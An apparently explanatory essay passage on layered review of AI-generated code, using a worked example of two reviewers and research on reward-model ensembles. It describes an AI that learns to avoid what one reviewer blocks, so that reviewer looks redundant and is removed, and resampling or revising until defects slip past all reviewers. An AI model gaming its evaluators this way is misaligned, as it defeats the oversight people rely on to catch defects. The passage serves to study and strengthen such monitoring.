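Suppose that of every 100 programs an AI writes, 50 are sound, 10 have a defect that reviewers A and B both always miss, and 40 have a defect that only B catches. The AI keeps writing new programs until one passes. With A alone, half of the accepted programs are defective. With B added, 10 in 60 are, or 17%. Both reviewers miss all the defects that still get through, but adding B has cut the share of accepted programs that are defective by two-thirds. That share stays the same however many attempts the AI needs.

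In Afrin and Shihab's model, the benefit of extra reviewers grows with the number of candidates. Going from one reviewer to four lowers the bound by 0.55 with 10 candidates and by 1.11 with 10,000, as long as ρ stays the same. ρ may change, but optimizing against one evaluator doesn't always make the others agree with it. Eisenstein and colleagues found that training a language model against one reward model made the reward models disagree more about its answers, especially when they had separate initial training. The others could then detect some of what the first overrated.

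Pressure to win approval can make a reviewer look absorbed when it isn't. If the AI in the example learns from rejections, it will stop writing the programs that B blocks. B will then catch nothing that A misses, and the team may remove it to save money. The AI could then go back to writing those programs, because A never objected to them. Political scientists face the same difficulty when they judge a president's power by counting vetoes, since legislators may not pass a bill they expect the president to veto. To find out what B contributes, the team should test it on programs from an AI trained against A alone.

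Revising or selecting work until reviewers approve can remove everything a second reviewer contributes. If two runs of a model differ only by chance, old objections lapse, and the defect remains, enough rounds will get it past both. A second reviewer also adds nothing if B overrates the same candidates that A overrates most, as with the assistant's lists. Keeping objections open prevents the loss in a revision loop, but correcting a shared preference for lists requires a reviewer or an outside test without that preference.
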